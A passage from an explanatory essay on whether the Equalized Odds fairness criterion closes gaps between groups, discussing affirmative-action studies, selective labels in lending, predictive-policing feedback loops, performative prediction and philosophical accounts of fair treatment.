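Students outside the laboratory also seem to respond to their chances of acceptance. *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital* examines a US Supreme Court ruling that reinstated affirmative action in three states. Racial gaps in SAT scores, school grades, attendance and college applications fell after the ruling. This suggests that some students invest more, well before they apply, when admission becomes more likely. Allowing universities to favour minority applicants is different from requiring equal error rates, so the study is stronger evidence that students respond to their chances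 of admission than that Equalized Odds would encourage them to invest.

Better chances of acceptance don't always encourage effort. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) describes a 2013 experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd in which workers invested significantly more after an affirmative-action policy ended than while it was in place. Workers who knew they would get the job had little reason to invest. But an easier standard can make studying worthwhile for a student who previously had no hope of admission.

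### How long does past inequality matter?

In an experiment with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine, Dianat and colleagues showed that past inequality can matter even after costs become equal. Training cost purple workers three times as much as green workers for the first ten rounds, then cost both groups the same for the rest of the experiment.

Firms saw a worker's colour and the average behaviour of each colour in earlier rounds, but no test result. Training was worthwhile only for workers with at least a two-thirds chance of getting the job. After ten rounds of equal costs, firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, which the experimenters later removed. In the version with a moderate subsidy for ten rounds, the results were these:

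| Stage | Firms hired green | Firms hired purple | Green workers trained | Purple workers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher costs for purple workers | 91% | 14% | 90% | 7% |
| Equal costs | 89% | 52% | 86% | 50% |
| Equal costs and subsidy | 73% | 70% | 76% | 65% |
| Equal costs, subsidy removed | 72% | 42% | 80% | 48% |

Equal costs removed more than half of the training gap, but 36 percentage points remained. Firms still hired fewer purple workers, and purple workers still trained less.

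The subsidy stage comes closest to a test of Equalized Odds, although Dianat and colleagues didn't design it as one. Firms didn't know whether an individual worker had trained, so trained and untrained workers of the same colour had the same chance of getting a job. The true and false positive rates for each colour were therefore both roughly equal to its hiring rate, and they nearly matched across colours when the hiring rates did.

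Under these conditions the training gap fell from 36 points to 11. Purple workers trained more, but 10 points of the 25-point drop came from green workers training less. When the subsidy ended, firms went back to hiring fewer purple workers and the gap widened to 32 points. This suggests that equal error rates can narrow a gap quickly, but that the gap may reopen if the decision maker stops meeting the criterion.

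But it is weak evidence that Equalized Odds equalizes incentives, because training did not affect a worker's chance of getting the job. Training paid off only because trained workers earned more once hired.

Dianat and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to do. About 85% of decisions were the best response to the participant's own stated beliefs, so participants mostly responded to incentives as they saw them. But beliefs changed slowly. During the moderate ten-round subsidy, firms' beliefs about purple workers would have justified hiring them without the subsidy in only 42% of encounters.

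When a subsidy was large enough to make hiring a purple worker profitable in every case, firms hired 86% of purple workers and 72% of green ones, but purple workers still trained less often (69% against 78%). After a moderate 20-round subsidy, a smaller gap of 13 points remained. The improvement is hard to judge because the gap in those sessions was only 8 points before the subsidy began.

In their investment model, Liu, Wilson and colleagues assume that people correctly estimate their reward for qualifying from what happens to others in their group. If people took several rounds to notice that a lender now treats their group equally, a gap between groups with equal costs would shrink gradually instead of closing in one round. It would still close if the lender kept to the rule for long enough.

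Real employers have sometimes kept up their new hiring patterns after a policy ended. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied an executive order that requires larger US federal contractors to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the local, qualified workforce. He used data from 1978 to 2004, including 36,030 workplaces whose firms became contractors and later stopped. The black share of employees, which averaged about 14% across workplaces, rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the five years after a workplace first came under the order, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the order stopped applying.

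Miller doesn't think that workers' investment explains this. The order applied to individual firms, so it should have had little effect on the rewards for training across the labour market. He argues that employers improved how they screened applicants, for example by developing job tests or training recruiters, and kept using the new methods. He can't rule out other explanations, such as employers revising their beliefs or black workers preferring workplaces with more black colleagues.

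Hardt and colleagues hoped that the burden of meeting Equalized Odds would push decision makers to collect better data. If Miller is right about screening, his results suggest that a different requirement may have had this effect on employers.

However, the result may not hold today. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) examines the same executive order with data from 2000 to 2014 and finds that winning a contract had no effect on firms' hiring or on the employment share of any minority group. Even random audits made no difference, which suggests weak enforcement. A requirement that employers can ignore is unlikely to change their screening or workers' incentive to train.

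### Does acceptance help both groups equally?

Under common transitions, acceptance has the same effect on equally qualified members of both groups, and so does rejection.

California's Proposition 209, which ended race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities in 1998, provides some evidence. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) linked the records of every first-year applicant to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages. He compared how outcomes changed for underrepresented minority applicants, mainly black and Hispanic, with how they changed for white and Asian applicants who had similar academic records.

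After the ban, minority applicants enrolled at less selective universities on average. Among the quarter with the weakest academic records, the share who completed a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points. Minority applicants' average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 were 5% lower. This decline came from Hispanic applicants, and Bleemer found no evidence of lower wages among black applicants. These averages include many people whom the ban didn't affect, so the effect on the others was probably much larger.

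The ban also discouraged applications. Each year, about 250 fewer black students and 900 fewer Hispanic students applied to the university, and almost 80% of them would probably have been admitted to at least one campus. Error rates among applicants could therefore be equal while qualified members of one group stay away, as in the lending simulations where people stop applying.

Bleemer also found that white and Asian applicants who just missed Berkeley's admission threshold before the ban did about as well later as those who just passed it, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from admission. If selective universities do help minority students more, then the groups' transitions differ in a way that would help a disadvantaged group catch up under Equalized Odds.

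But the repeated-round models track how qualified each group's applicants are, rather than their later degrees and wages. Most people apply to university only once or twice, so a qualification gap among applicants closes only if later cohorts are better prepared. Graduates' higher earnings may or may not help their children or younger neighbours prepare.

*Affirmative action and university fit* draws a different conclusion from Proposition 209. It reports that minority graduation rates within the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and it attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students' preparation and their campus. On this account, admission to a more selective university can harm a student who is less prepared for it.

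The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Bleemer tracked all applicants, wherever they enrolled, and argues that earlier studies lacked the data to separate the effect of the ban from changes in who applied and enrolled. The university's graduation rate can rise if it admits fewer students with weak preparation, even if the students who no longer get in do worse elsewhere.

A broader study of state affirmative action bans also found harm. Researchers used census survey data on black, Hispanic and white adults born between 1970 and 1994 to compare people who were under 17 when their state introduced a ban with those who were older (*Report Examines Long-Term Outcomes of State-Level Affirmative Action Bans*, The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2025). Relative to white men, black men became 1.1 percentage points less likely to earn a degree and Hispanic men 1.6 points less likely.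 These averages cover whole cohorts, not only people who applied to selective universities.

How decision makers treat people after accepting them also matters. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 newly hired cashiers in 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 working days. A computer assigned shifts, so cashiers worked with different managers on different days without choosing them. Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people pair North African and French names with words for good and bad workers.

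When the manager was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers performed worse relative to their colleagues. Their absence rate rose by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 1.6% among all cashiers. They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than other cashiers. Over all days, the difference was 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

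In surveys, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, but they didn't report that those managers disliked them. Glover and colleagues think that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Only half of the cashiers answered the survey, so this explanation is less certain than the effect. The managers also took the bias test about 17 months after the working days in the data, although Glover and colleagues think it unlikely that managing these cashiers influenced their scores.

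The study measures daily performance rather than investment in skills, so it doesn't test the investment rule. But it shows that being hired can benefit one group less than another. If an employer judges who is qualified from past performance, minority workers will look less qualified than they would under unbiased managers. Equal error rates in hiring wouldn't remove this difference, because it arises after people are hired. Changing how managers behave could remove it quickly, since the cashiers' performance varied with which manager was in charge that day.

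Estimating transition probabilities requires records of both decisions and later outcomes. Zezulka and Genin used Swiss unemployment data that include both, but they compared policies by simulation, and a place on a training programme may affect people differently from a loan or a job offer. For credit markets, Liu, Wilson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Aneja and Avenancio-León as an example of a harmful feedback loop. But models of lending under fairness constraints mostly use assumed changes in credit scores or repayment rates.

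### Studies that could settle the matter

A laboratory experiment could test Equalized Odds directly at little cost. Workers of one colour would face higher training costs at first and equal costs later, as in Dianat and colleagues' experiment. A computer would act as the employer, hiring 80% of trained workers and 20% of untrained workers of each colour. Kidd, Carlin and Pot used computerized employers in a 2008 experiment.

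The experimenter could tell some participants the two error rates and show others only how earlier workers of their own colour had fared. If the gap closed at once in both conditions, that would support the investment rule. If it closed only for participants who knew the error rates, while the ratio of the two colours' odds stayed fixed for the others, that would support imitation.

Such an experiment couldn't show whether real groups have equal costs or whether a group's past success makes it easier for its members to qualify, because the experimenter sets the costs. This limitation applies to all the laboratory evidence above, so a field study is also necessary.

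Researchers could run an experiment with a job-training programme that selects applicants in many separate towns. They would randomly choose half of the towns to use Equalized Odds, while the rest kept their usual selection rule. They would have to randomize by town because people learn from their neighbours, so treating one applicant differently could affect others nearby. Including both segregated and well-mixed towns would help show whether a gap lasts because people imitate only their own group.

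The researchers would need to test the skills of a random sample of each group in every round, including people who were rejected or never applied. They would also need to record training costs, what people believe about their chances, and how the programme treats people it accepts. They could then tell whether a lasting gap came from slow learning, unequal costs or unequal treatment after acceptance.

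How many people the study needs depends on how fast the gap changes. Suppose the gap starts at 0.30 everywhere and stays there under the usual rule. If Equalized Odds reduced it to 0.21 in one round, as in the earlier example with common transitions, a sample of about 900 people from each group under each rule would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people mostly imitate their own group and only 1% copy someone from the other group, the gap would fall only to 0.294, and the study would need about 200,000 people from each group under each rule. These figures assume that people's outcomes are independent, so a study of whole towns would need more people.

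Researchers could instead wait for a slow change to accumulate over many rounds. A training course that admits people every three months would complete ten rounds in two and a half years.

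## Whether Equalized Odds can be measured and kept

In every model so far where Equalized Odds closes a gap, the decision maker meets it exactly. To meet it exactly, a lender must know what share of each group's qualified and unqualified applicants it accepts. In practice, it has to estimate those shares from records that its own decisions produced, then apply the resulting rule to people who may have changed since.

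### Outcomes nobody sees

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because past decisions select which ones appear in the data. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they reject, and courts with the defendants they detain.

Equalized Odds cannot be checked using only the people a rule accepts, because among them the true and false positive rates are both 100% in every group, whatever the rule.

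A more careful lender might test a new rule on past borrowers, who got their loans under an earlier rule. Suppose two groups had 1,000 applicants each, and 700 people in the first group but only 200 in the second got loans under the earlier rule.

| Accepted by the new rule | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified past borrowers | 400 of 500 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Unqualified past borrowers | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
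| All qualified applicants | 450 of 600 (75%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| All unqualified applicants | 60 of 400 (15%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

Among past borrowers, the rule meets Equalized Odds and the incentive to qualify seems to be 0.6 in both groups. Among all applicants, the incentive is 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. If people follow the investment rule with a reward of 1 and costs uniform between 0 and 1, the groups' qualification rates will be 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points, even though the lender's records would show full compliance.

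The second group does worse because the earlier lender accepted only that group's strongest applicants. The qualified people it turned away had weaker applications, so a cutoff that accepts 80% of qualified past borrowers rejects many of them. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, give conditions under which the remaining unfairness always falls on the group that earlier decision makers treated more harshly.

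They found this pattern in records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a rule to predict who was carrying a weapon, using data on people the police had stopped, and adjusted it to meet Equalized Odds. Among the people stopped, the rule wrongly targeted 14% of the innocent in every racial group. They estimated that across the whole city it would target 15% of innocent white people, 17% of innocent black people and 22% of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates are rough because they assume that the people police stopped resembled others of the same race in the same precinct.

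Without such an assumption, the data provide very little information about the groups' error rates. In the lending example, 800 people in the second group have no past loan, and the new rule accepts 120 of them. If those 120 would all default and the other 680 would all repay, the group's true positive rate is 10%. In the opposite case, it is 91%. The range for the first group is 55% to 82%, so the records are compatible with equal true positive rates and with a large gap in either direction.

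The lender can do much better if past decisions depended only on features it has on record. If one in four people with a certain record got a loan, each of those borrowers can be counted as four applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use this kind of weighting in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* to estimate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They warn that figures based on observed outcomes alone could mislead regulators who apply the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act. But the weighting fails if loan officers also relied on impressions they never wrote down, or if nobody with a certain record ever got a loan.

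### Lending in order to learn

A lender can collect the missing outcomes by accepting some people it would otherwise reject. In the second group above, the new rule rejects 780 people, of whom 150 would repay. If the lender gave loans to a random tenth of the 780, about 63 of the 78 borrowers would default. The lender would lose money, and those who defaulted would have worse credit.

In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019) worked out how much of this learning is necessary when the population stays the same. Their algorithm starts by accepting everyone, which reveals every outcome and makes the error rates equal. It then uses only rules whose false positive rates it can certify as nearly equal, so with high probability the rates stay nearly equal in every round. Halving the permitted difference takes about four times as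 many applicants in the opening phase. They proved that the overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness can't be substantially improved. The same method works for false negative rates, but the guarantee covers only one rate at a time, and Equalized Odds requires both.

If decisions change who is qualified, those early records go out of date. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, addresses this case with a lender that trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The lender then measures the gap using real outcomes for accepted people and predicted ones for rejected people.

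Even if the predictions are equally good for both groups, they can make the gap in qualification rates look smaller than it is. The error in a group's measured rate is the share of the group that the lender rejects, times the average prediction error for those people. Suppose the model overstates repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected people in both groups, and the lender rejects 30% of one group and 80% of the other. The measured rates are then 3 and 8 points too high. If the second group has the lower true rate, the gap looks 5 points smaller than it is. An algorithm designed to reduce the measured gap may learn to exploit this error.

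Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the true gap stays within a chosen tolerance if the measured gap and the error from predictions each stay within half that tolerance. The lender can't observe the prediction error among rejected people, but it can estimate an upper limit using people it accepted in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. The lender can reduce the error by improving the model or by rejecting fewer people in the group with poor predictions.

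They built these conditions into a reinforcement learning algorithm called SELLF. It penalizes both the measured gap and policies that separate accepted and rejected people so sharply that data on one set reveals little about the other. They tested it in simulations that included lending and a Brazilian school exam. In the exam simulation, the decision maker chooses students for a preparatory course, and a student is qualified if they pass the exam.

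| Algorithm | Gap in true positive rates, lending | Qualification gap, school exam |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward only | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Three fairness algorithms that use accepted people's outcomes | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Fairness algorithm that knows everyone's outcome | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In lending, the three fairness algorithms behaved much like the one that ignored fairness. They measured true positive rates among accepted people, where the gap between groups is always zero, so they had nothing to correct. SELLF did as well as an algorithm with full information, but the lender gave up much of its profit. The lender's resources grew from 1,000 to about 1,250, compared with about 1,620 when it pursued only reward.

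The school exam simulation tests long-term fairness more directly, because its target was the qualification gap itself. Better measurement solved the problem in the lending simulation, but here no algorithm reached the target of 0.05, even with everyone's true outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that students' starting points and the assumed changes over time mattered more than the decisions did.

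None of these experiments tested Equalized Odds. SELLF's theory assumes that everyone the lender might reject has had some chance of acceptance. A version that always rejected the least promising applicants still kept the lending gap to 0.05. But each algorithm trained for 500,000 simulated steps, and experimenting on real people is harder to justify. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* gives the example of an experiment in which a court decides bail by tossing a coin.

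### When records follow decisions

The outcomes a decision maker does observe can also misrepresent the gap. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime. The officer records any crime discovered there, but crime in the other area goes unrecorded.

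If both areas have the same crime rate, no one can learn this from the records. The share of patrols settles at a random value, and the initial records determine how likely each value is. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely in the long run. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the second area, although it has only 52% of the crime. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a record, each record leads to more visits, and nothing in the process sends patrols back to the first area.

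Counting crimes that residents report makes the problem less severe, because the reports come from both areas. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives the second area 54% of patrols. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. They also simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods using estimates of drug use. The first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it received all of them when only patrol discoveries counted.

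The proposed remedy is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often police go there. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but one gets 90% of the patrols and so produces 90 of every 100 records. Discarding 90% of that area's records and 10% of the other's leaves nine from each. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split.

Real crime patterns may interrupt the feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore data and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily. The bias depended on how newly discovered and reported crime shifted between neighbourhoods.

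The policing model shows why an auditor can't rely on recorded outcomes to tell whether a gap is closing, although the model doesn't include Equalized Odds. Two identical areas can appear to move further apart every year in the recorded data. A court that calculates its true positive rate from recorded offenders has a related problem, because the rate leaves out offenders in places the police rarely visit.

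### Yesterday's rule and today's population

A lender's error rates may change after it has measured them correctly, but they don't have to. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a fixed rule continues to meet Equalized Odds when qualification rates change, as long as the distribution of features stays the same among each group's qualified members and among its unqualified members. Suppose a group's qualification rate rises from 0.3 to 0.45 under these conditions, while the true positive rate stays at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.2. The group's acceptance rate rises from 0.38 to 0.47, so a lender committed to demographic parity would generally have to change its cutoffs.

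This condition holds in Zhang and colleagues' model of repeated lending, but it can easily fail in practice because newly qualified people may still have weak records. Suppose a lender accepts 240 of the worse-off group's 300 qualified members and 140 of its 700 unqualified ones. A training programme then enables 100 of the unqualified people to repay, but their credit records stay the same, and the lender still accepts 40 of them. It now accepts 280 of 400 qualified people (70%) and 100 of 600 unqualified people (17%). If the other group's rates are still 80% and 20%, the lender now violates Equalized Odds because more people in the worse-off group can repay.

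Predictions can cause such changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest when it expects a borrower to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose the chance of default is 10% plus half the chance the bank predicted. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, both figures approach 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

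Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best fit for the population that results from its use. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if, among other conditions, small changes in the model have only small effects on the population. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Their theorem covers overall prediction error and does not address whether error rates are equal between groups. A lender that imposes Equalized Odds whenever it retrains equalizes error rates on a population shaped by its previous rule. The new rule can then change the population and make the error rates unequal again, until both the rule and the population settle.

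Equalized Odds can fail even if the people stay the same. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, proved that a rule's error rates can change because people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 500 patients, and 100 in each group would develop complications without treatment. A tool flags 80 of those 100 and 80 of the other 400, so both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Doctors then treat every flagged patient in the first group, which prevents half of the complications those patients would have had, but ignore the tool in the second. In the first group, the true positive rate falls to 67% (40 of 60) and the false positive rate rises to 27% (120 of 440), while the second group's rates don't change.

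| Flagged patients, by recorded outcome | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 40 of 60 (67%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| No complications | 120 of 440 (27%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The tool now seems to violate Equalized Odds, and to be less accurate for the first group, because it helped doctors prevent complications in that group. Mishler and Dalmasso's example uses loans that help people buy homes. Their predictor selects people at random, so in each group it initially selects 31% of both future homeowners and everyone else. With their parameters, if lenders then approve everyone it selects in one group, those rates become 35% and 14% in that group. The predictions in both examples still satisfy demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Jin and colleagues also found that fairness can be lost after deployment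 and proposed an algorithm to preserve it.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging predictions by what would have happened under a fixed course of action, such as no treatment. By that standard, the hospital's tool still has rates of 80% and 20% in both groups. But nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, so outcomes are again missing. Lending already uses such a standard, since a qualified applicant is one who would repay if accepted. The difficulty is therefore greater in medicine or criminal justice, where decision makers often act to prevent the outcome they predict.

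### When a lender underestimates a group

Poor measurement can also strengthen the case for a fairness constraint. Liu and colleagues used a lending model to show that constraints can push a bank to lend too much. They also considered a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. This bank already lends the group too little, so pushing it to lend more is more likely to help.

In the earlier example of that model, the unconstrained bank accepted the best 20 of the disadvantaged group's 100 members. Suppose it now mistakes ten of those 20 for people with a 0.75 chance of repaying. It accepts only the other ten, and the group's average score rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. A constraint therefore helps the group over a wider range of acceptance rates, 10% to 64% instead of 20% to 50%.

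Liu and colleagues also proved that, under demographic parity, such a bank accepts fewer people in the group than it would with accurate scores. The same is true of Equal Opportunity under a further condition. A bank under either constraint is therefore less likely to lend too much. Liu and colleagues did not study Equalized Odds, but it could help in a similar way if it forced the bank to accept more of the qualified people it had overlooked.

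A bank that has underestimated a group for years has few records of that group's qualified members. In a simulated lending example, Kallus and Zhou found that a rule equalizing true positive rates among past borrowers always set a stricter cutoff for the disadvantaged group than full data would justify. A constraint may therefore help most where a group's scores are too low, but correct only part of the underestimate.

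### Which failures belong to the criterion?

Some gaps would remain even if an auditor could tell the lender after each round exactly who had been qualified, including everyone it rejected, and the lender adjusted its rule until the error rates matched. These gaps come from unequal costs, from imitation within isolated communities, or from groups whose success helps their own members. The models of these gaps already assume exact compliance, so the gaps remain because Equalized Odds itself fails to close them, not because it is hard to measure or maintain. A noisier test for one group would also remain a problem, because knowing the error rates doesn't make the test more informative.

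The gap in the lending table, by contrast, is a failure of measurement. With the auditor's help, the lender would find that its true positive rates were 75% and 50%, and correcting its rule would give both groups the same incentive. Measurement also fails when a lender keeps using an outdated rule, or when crime records make two identical areas look different.

If a bank reported equal error rates for ten years and the qualification gap didn't change, its record wouldn't refute the argument from equal incentives unless someone had also estimated how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

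Without the imaginary auditor, a regulator can still check demographic parity by counting applications and acceptances. But to check Equalized Odds, it needs reliable estimates of whether people who never got a loan would have repaid one, and the surest way to get them is to have lenders accept some applicants who will probably default.

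## Whether an unequal outcome makes the decision rule unfair

Suppose a regulator found that a lender had met Equalized Odds for ten years, while the share of people who were qualified stayed at 60% in one group and 30% in the other. Some philosophers would say that the lender treated everyone fairly and that society should deal with the gap. Others would hold the lender partly responsible if it could foresee that its decisions would sustain the gap. More data wouldn't settle this, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the lender and still disagree about its obligations.

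### Fair treatment and just outcomes

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness, which concerns how a procedure treats the individuals it assesses, from distributive justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens are spread across society. He calls the criteria for the two "logically independent". For example, women could hold too few senior posts even if nobody hired or promoted with bias, and a firm could unfairly pass over a better-qualified woman even if women already held their share.

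Hinsch also holds that if a procedure is fair to every member of a group, it is fair to the group. Lenders give loans to individuals, so if they treat each applicant equally, the group has no further complaint of unfairness. But he argues that lasting gaps, when unjust, call for redistribution and other direct measures as well as fair procedures.

A defender of Equalized Odds can borrow this argument, but Hinsch rejects equal error rates. He defended a measure based on them in 2023 and now considers that a mistake. He thinks equal treatment requires sufficiency, which means that a given prediction is equally likely to be right in every group. Error rates are calculated separately for people who are qualified and people who aren't, and the lender doesn't know which applicants are qualified when it decides. It does know what it predicted, so Hinsch would ask how likely that prediction is to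 be wrong.

In the first lending example, where the two criteria conflict, the lender rejects 440 people in the higher-rate group, of whom 120 would have repaid, and 620 in the lower-rate group, of whom 60 would have repaid. So 27% of rejections in the higher-rate group are mistakes, compared with 10% in the lower-rate group. The lender meets Equalized Odds, but by Hinsch's standard its rejections are unfair to the better-off group.

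Philosophers also dispute his kind of criterion. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* discusses calibration, which requires a given risk score to mean the same thing in every group. It argues that we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that we should judge algorithms the same way. So even people who agree that fairness is about treatment may disagree about whether Equalized Odds describes fair treatment.

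### Sharing responsibility for a gap

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, takes the opposing view. In an abstract of the argument for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), Eidelson distinguishes two complaints. The first, from Deborah Hellman, is that a decision may compound an injustice the person has already suffered, as when a bank rejects someone for having no savings after years of unfairly low pay. The second is that a decision procedure may contribute to future injustice by sustaining patterns that undermine equality of status and opportunity. Eidelson doubts the first complaint and thinks the second matters more.

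This forward-looking complaint applies to the gatekeeper in Paaßen and colleagues' model. The gatekeeper never makes a mistake, but its decisions widen the gap every round, and it could have chosen a rule that closed the gap. The complaint doesn't apply to the lender in a town where loans have no effect on later qualification, because that lender doesn't add to the gap, even if the gap lasts for decades. So even on this view, an unequal outcome makes a rule unfair only if the rule helps to keep the gap open and the decision maker had a better option.

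*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses an argument by Lazar and Stone that the same difference in error rates is more troubling when the disadvantaged group suffers greater background injustice. This would make Equalized Odds more urgent in an unjust society, but it doesn't address a gap in outcomes that remains once error rates are equal. The paper itself compares a predictive policing system with one based on cameras and argues that the two would still seem morally different if their false positive rates matched, so statistical criteria must leave out something morally relevant.

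Part of the disagreement is about word choice, since Hinsch could call a gap unjust where someone else calls it unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats the choice between those words as less important than the complaints themselves. But the disagreement over whether the lender has to change its rule is substantive.

### Who counts as equally deserving?

Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, identified what one must assume about qualified people for Equalized Odds to count as equal opportunity. They used economic models that divide the influences on a person's prospects into circumstances, such as race or family background, and effort. Effort includes everything people can fairly be held responsible for, including talent and ambition. A policy meets the Rawlsian version of equal opportunity if people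 who make equal efforts have the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

Let d be what a person deserves for their effort and a what they actually get. Their advantage is

u = a − d.

Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, and that qualified people deserve 1 and unqualified people 0. An applicant's advantage is what they receive minus what they deserve. A qualified applicant then has an advantage of 0 if accepted and −1 if rejected, and an unqualified applicant has 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. Rawlsian equality requires that, among people who deserve the same, each advantage is equally likely in every group. True positive rates and false positive rates must therefore be equal across groups, which is the definition of Equalized Odds.

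If everyone is equally deserving, whether qualified or not, the same reasoning leads to demographic parity. The choice between Equalized Odds and demographic parity therefore depends on whether qualification is a fair measure of what people deserve. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* warns that labels may be "tainted by past injustices" and that anyone using Equalized Odds should first check for this in their specific context. The Rawlsian model also requires that neither a person's circumstances nor the policy itself affects their effort.

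Feedback can make one group more qualified than another even when neither seems more deserving. Suppose two groups each contain 100 unqualified people and are alike in every other way. Of those who get a loan, 30% become qualified, compared with 10% of those who don't. A prejudiced lender accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, so the next round starts with 30 qualified people in the favoured group and 10 in the other. A new lender then takes over, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. It accepts 38 people from the favoured group and 26 from the other. The new lender meets Equalized Odds, but the difference of 12 comes entirely from the first lender's prejudice.

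If the earlier lender had also met Equalized Odds, its mistakes would still have made some people qualified and not others. But equally qualified people would have had the same chance of benefiting regardless of group, so the Rawlsian objection would be much weaker.

The question is harder when one group faces higher costs. In the investment model, costs ran up to 1 in the first group, where 60% qualified, and up to 1.5 in the second, where 40% did. The person with the median cost qualifies in the first group, at a cost of 0.5, but not in the second, where qualifying would cost 0.75. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that come from unchosen circumstances, may say that these two people deserve the same outcome. Roemer proposed measuring effort by a person's rank within their own group. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna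 has three and Ben has seven. A Rawlsian would give Alice and Bob the same job prospects. Under Roemer's approach, Alice would have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex.

If we rank the people in each group by their costs, from lowest to highest, those between the 40th and 60th percentiles are qualified in one group but not in the other. Under Equalized Odds, they have an 80% chance of acceptance in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. The view that people at the same rank should have the same chance supports demographic parity, because equal chances at every rank would make the groups' overall acceptance rates equal.

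The assumption about desert is especially doubtful in criminal justice. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026), parental neglect, financial stress and experience of domestic violence can all raise a person's predicted risk of reoffending. Two offenders who both reoffend may not be equally to blame.

### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates are a poor test of equal treatment. They would usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everybody. Suppose a lender knows that each applicant has either a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of repaying, and lends to everyone above 0.8:

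| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 0.9 chance | 80 | 20 |
| People with a 0.5 chance | 20 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 88% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 5% |

Applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision, but error rates differ widely between the groups. These rates depend on how many people in each group are well above or below the threshold, whereas whether the lender discriminates depends on where it sets that threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

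Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated the harm of equal error rates with data from Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain everyone whose risk is above 25%. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain white defendants above 17% and black defendants above 31%. The court would then detain some white defendants who posed too little risk and release some black defendants who posed too much, whose victims would often be black. (One sentence of the paper assigns the two thresholds the other way round, but its account of who is harmed fits only this reading.) Equalized Odds would restrict the court further, since it also requires equal true positive rates.

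The calculation assumes that behaviour is fixed. Jung and colleagues dropped that assumption and showed that a court minimizing crime would equalize error rates.

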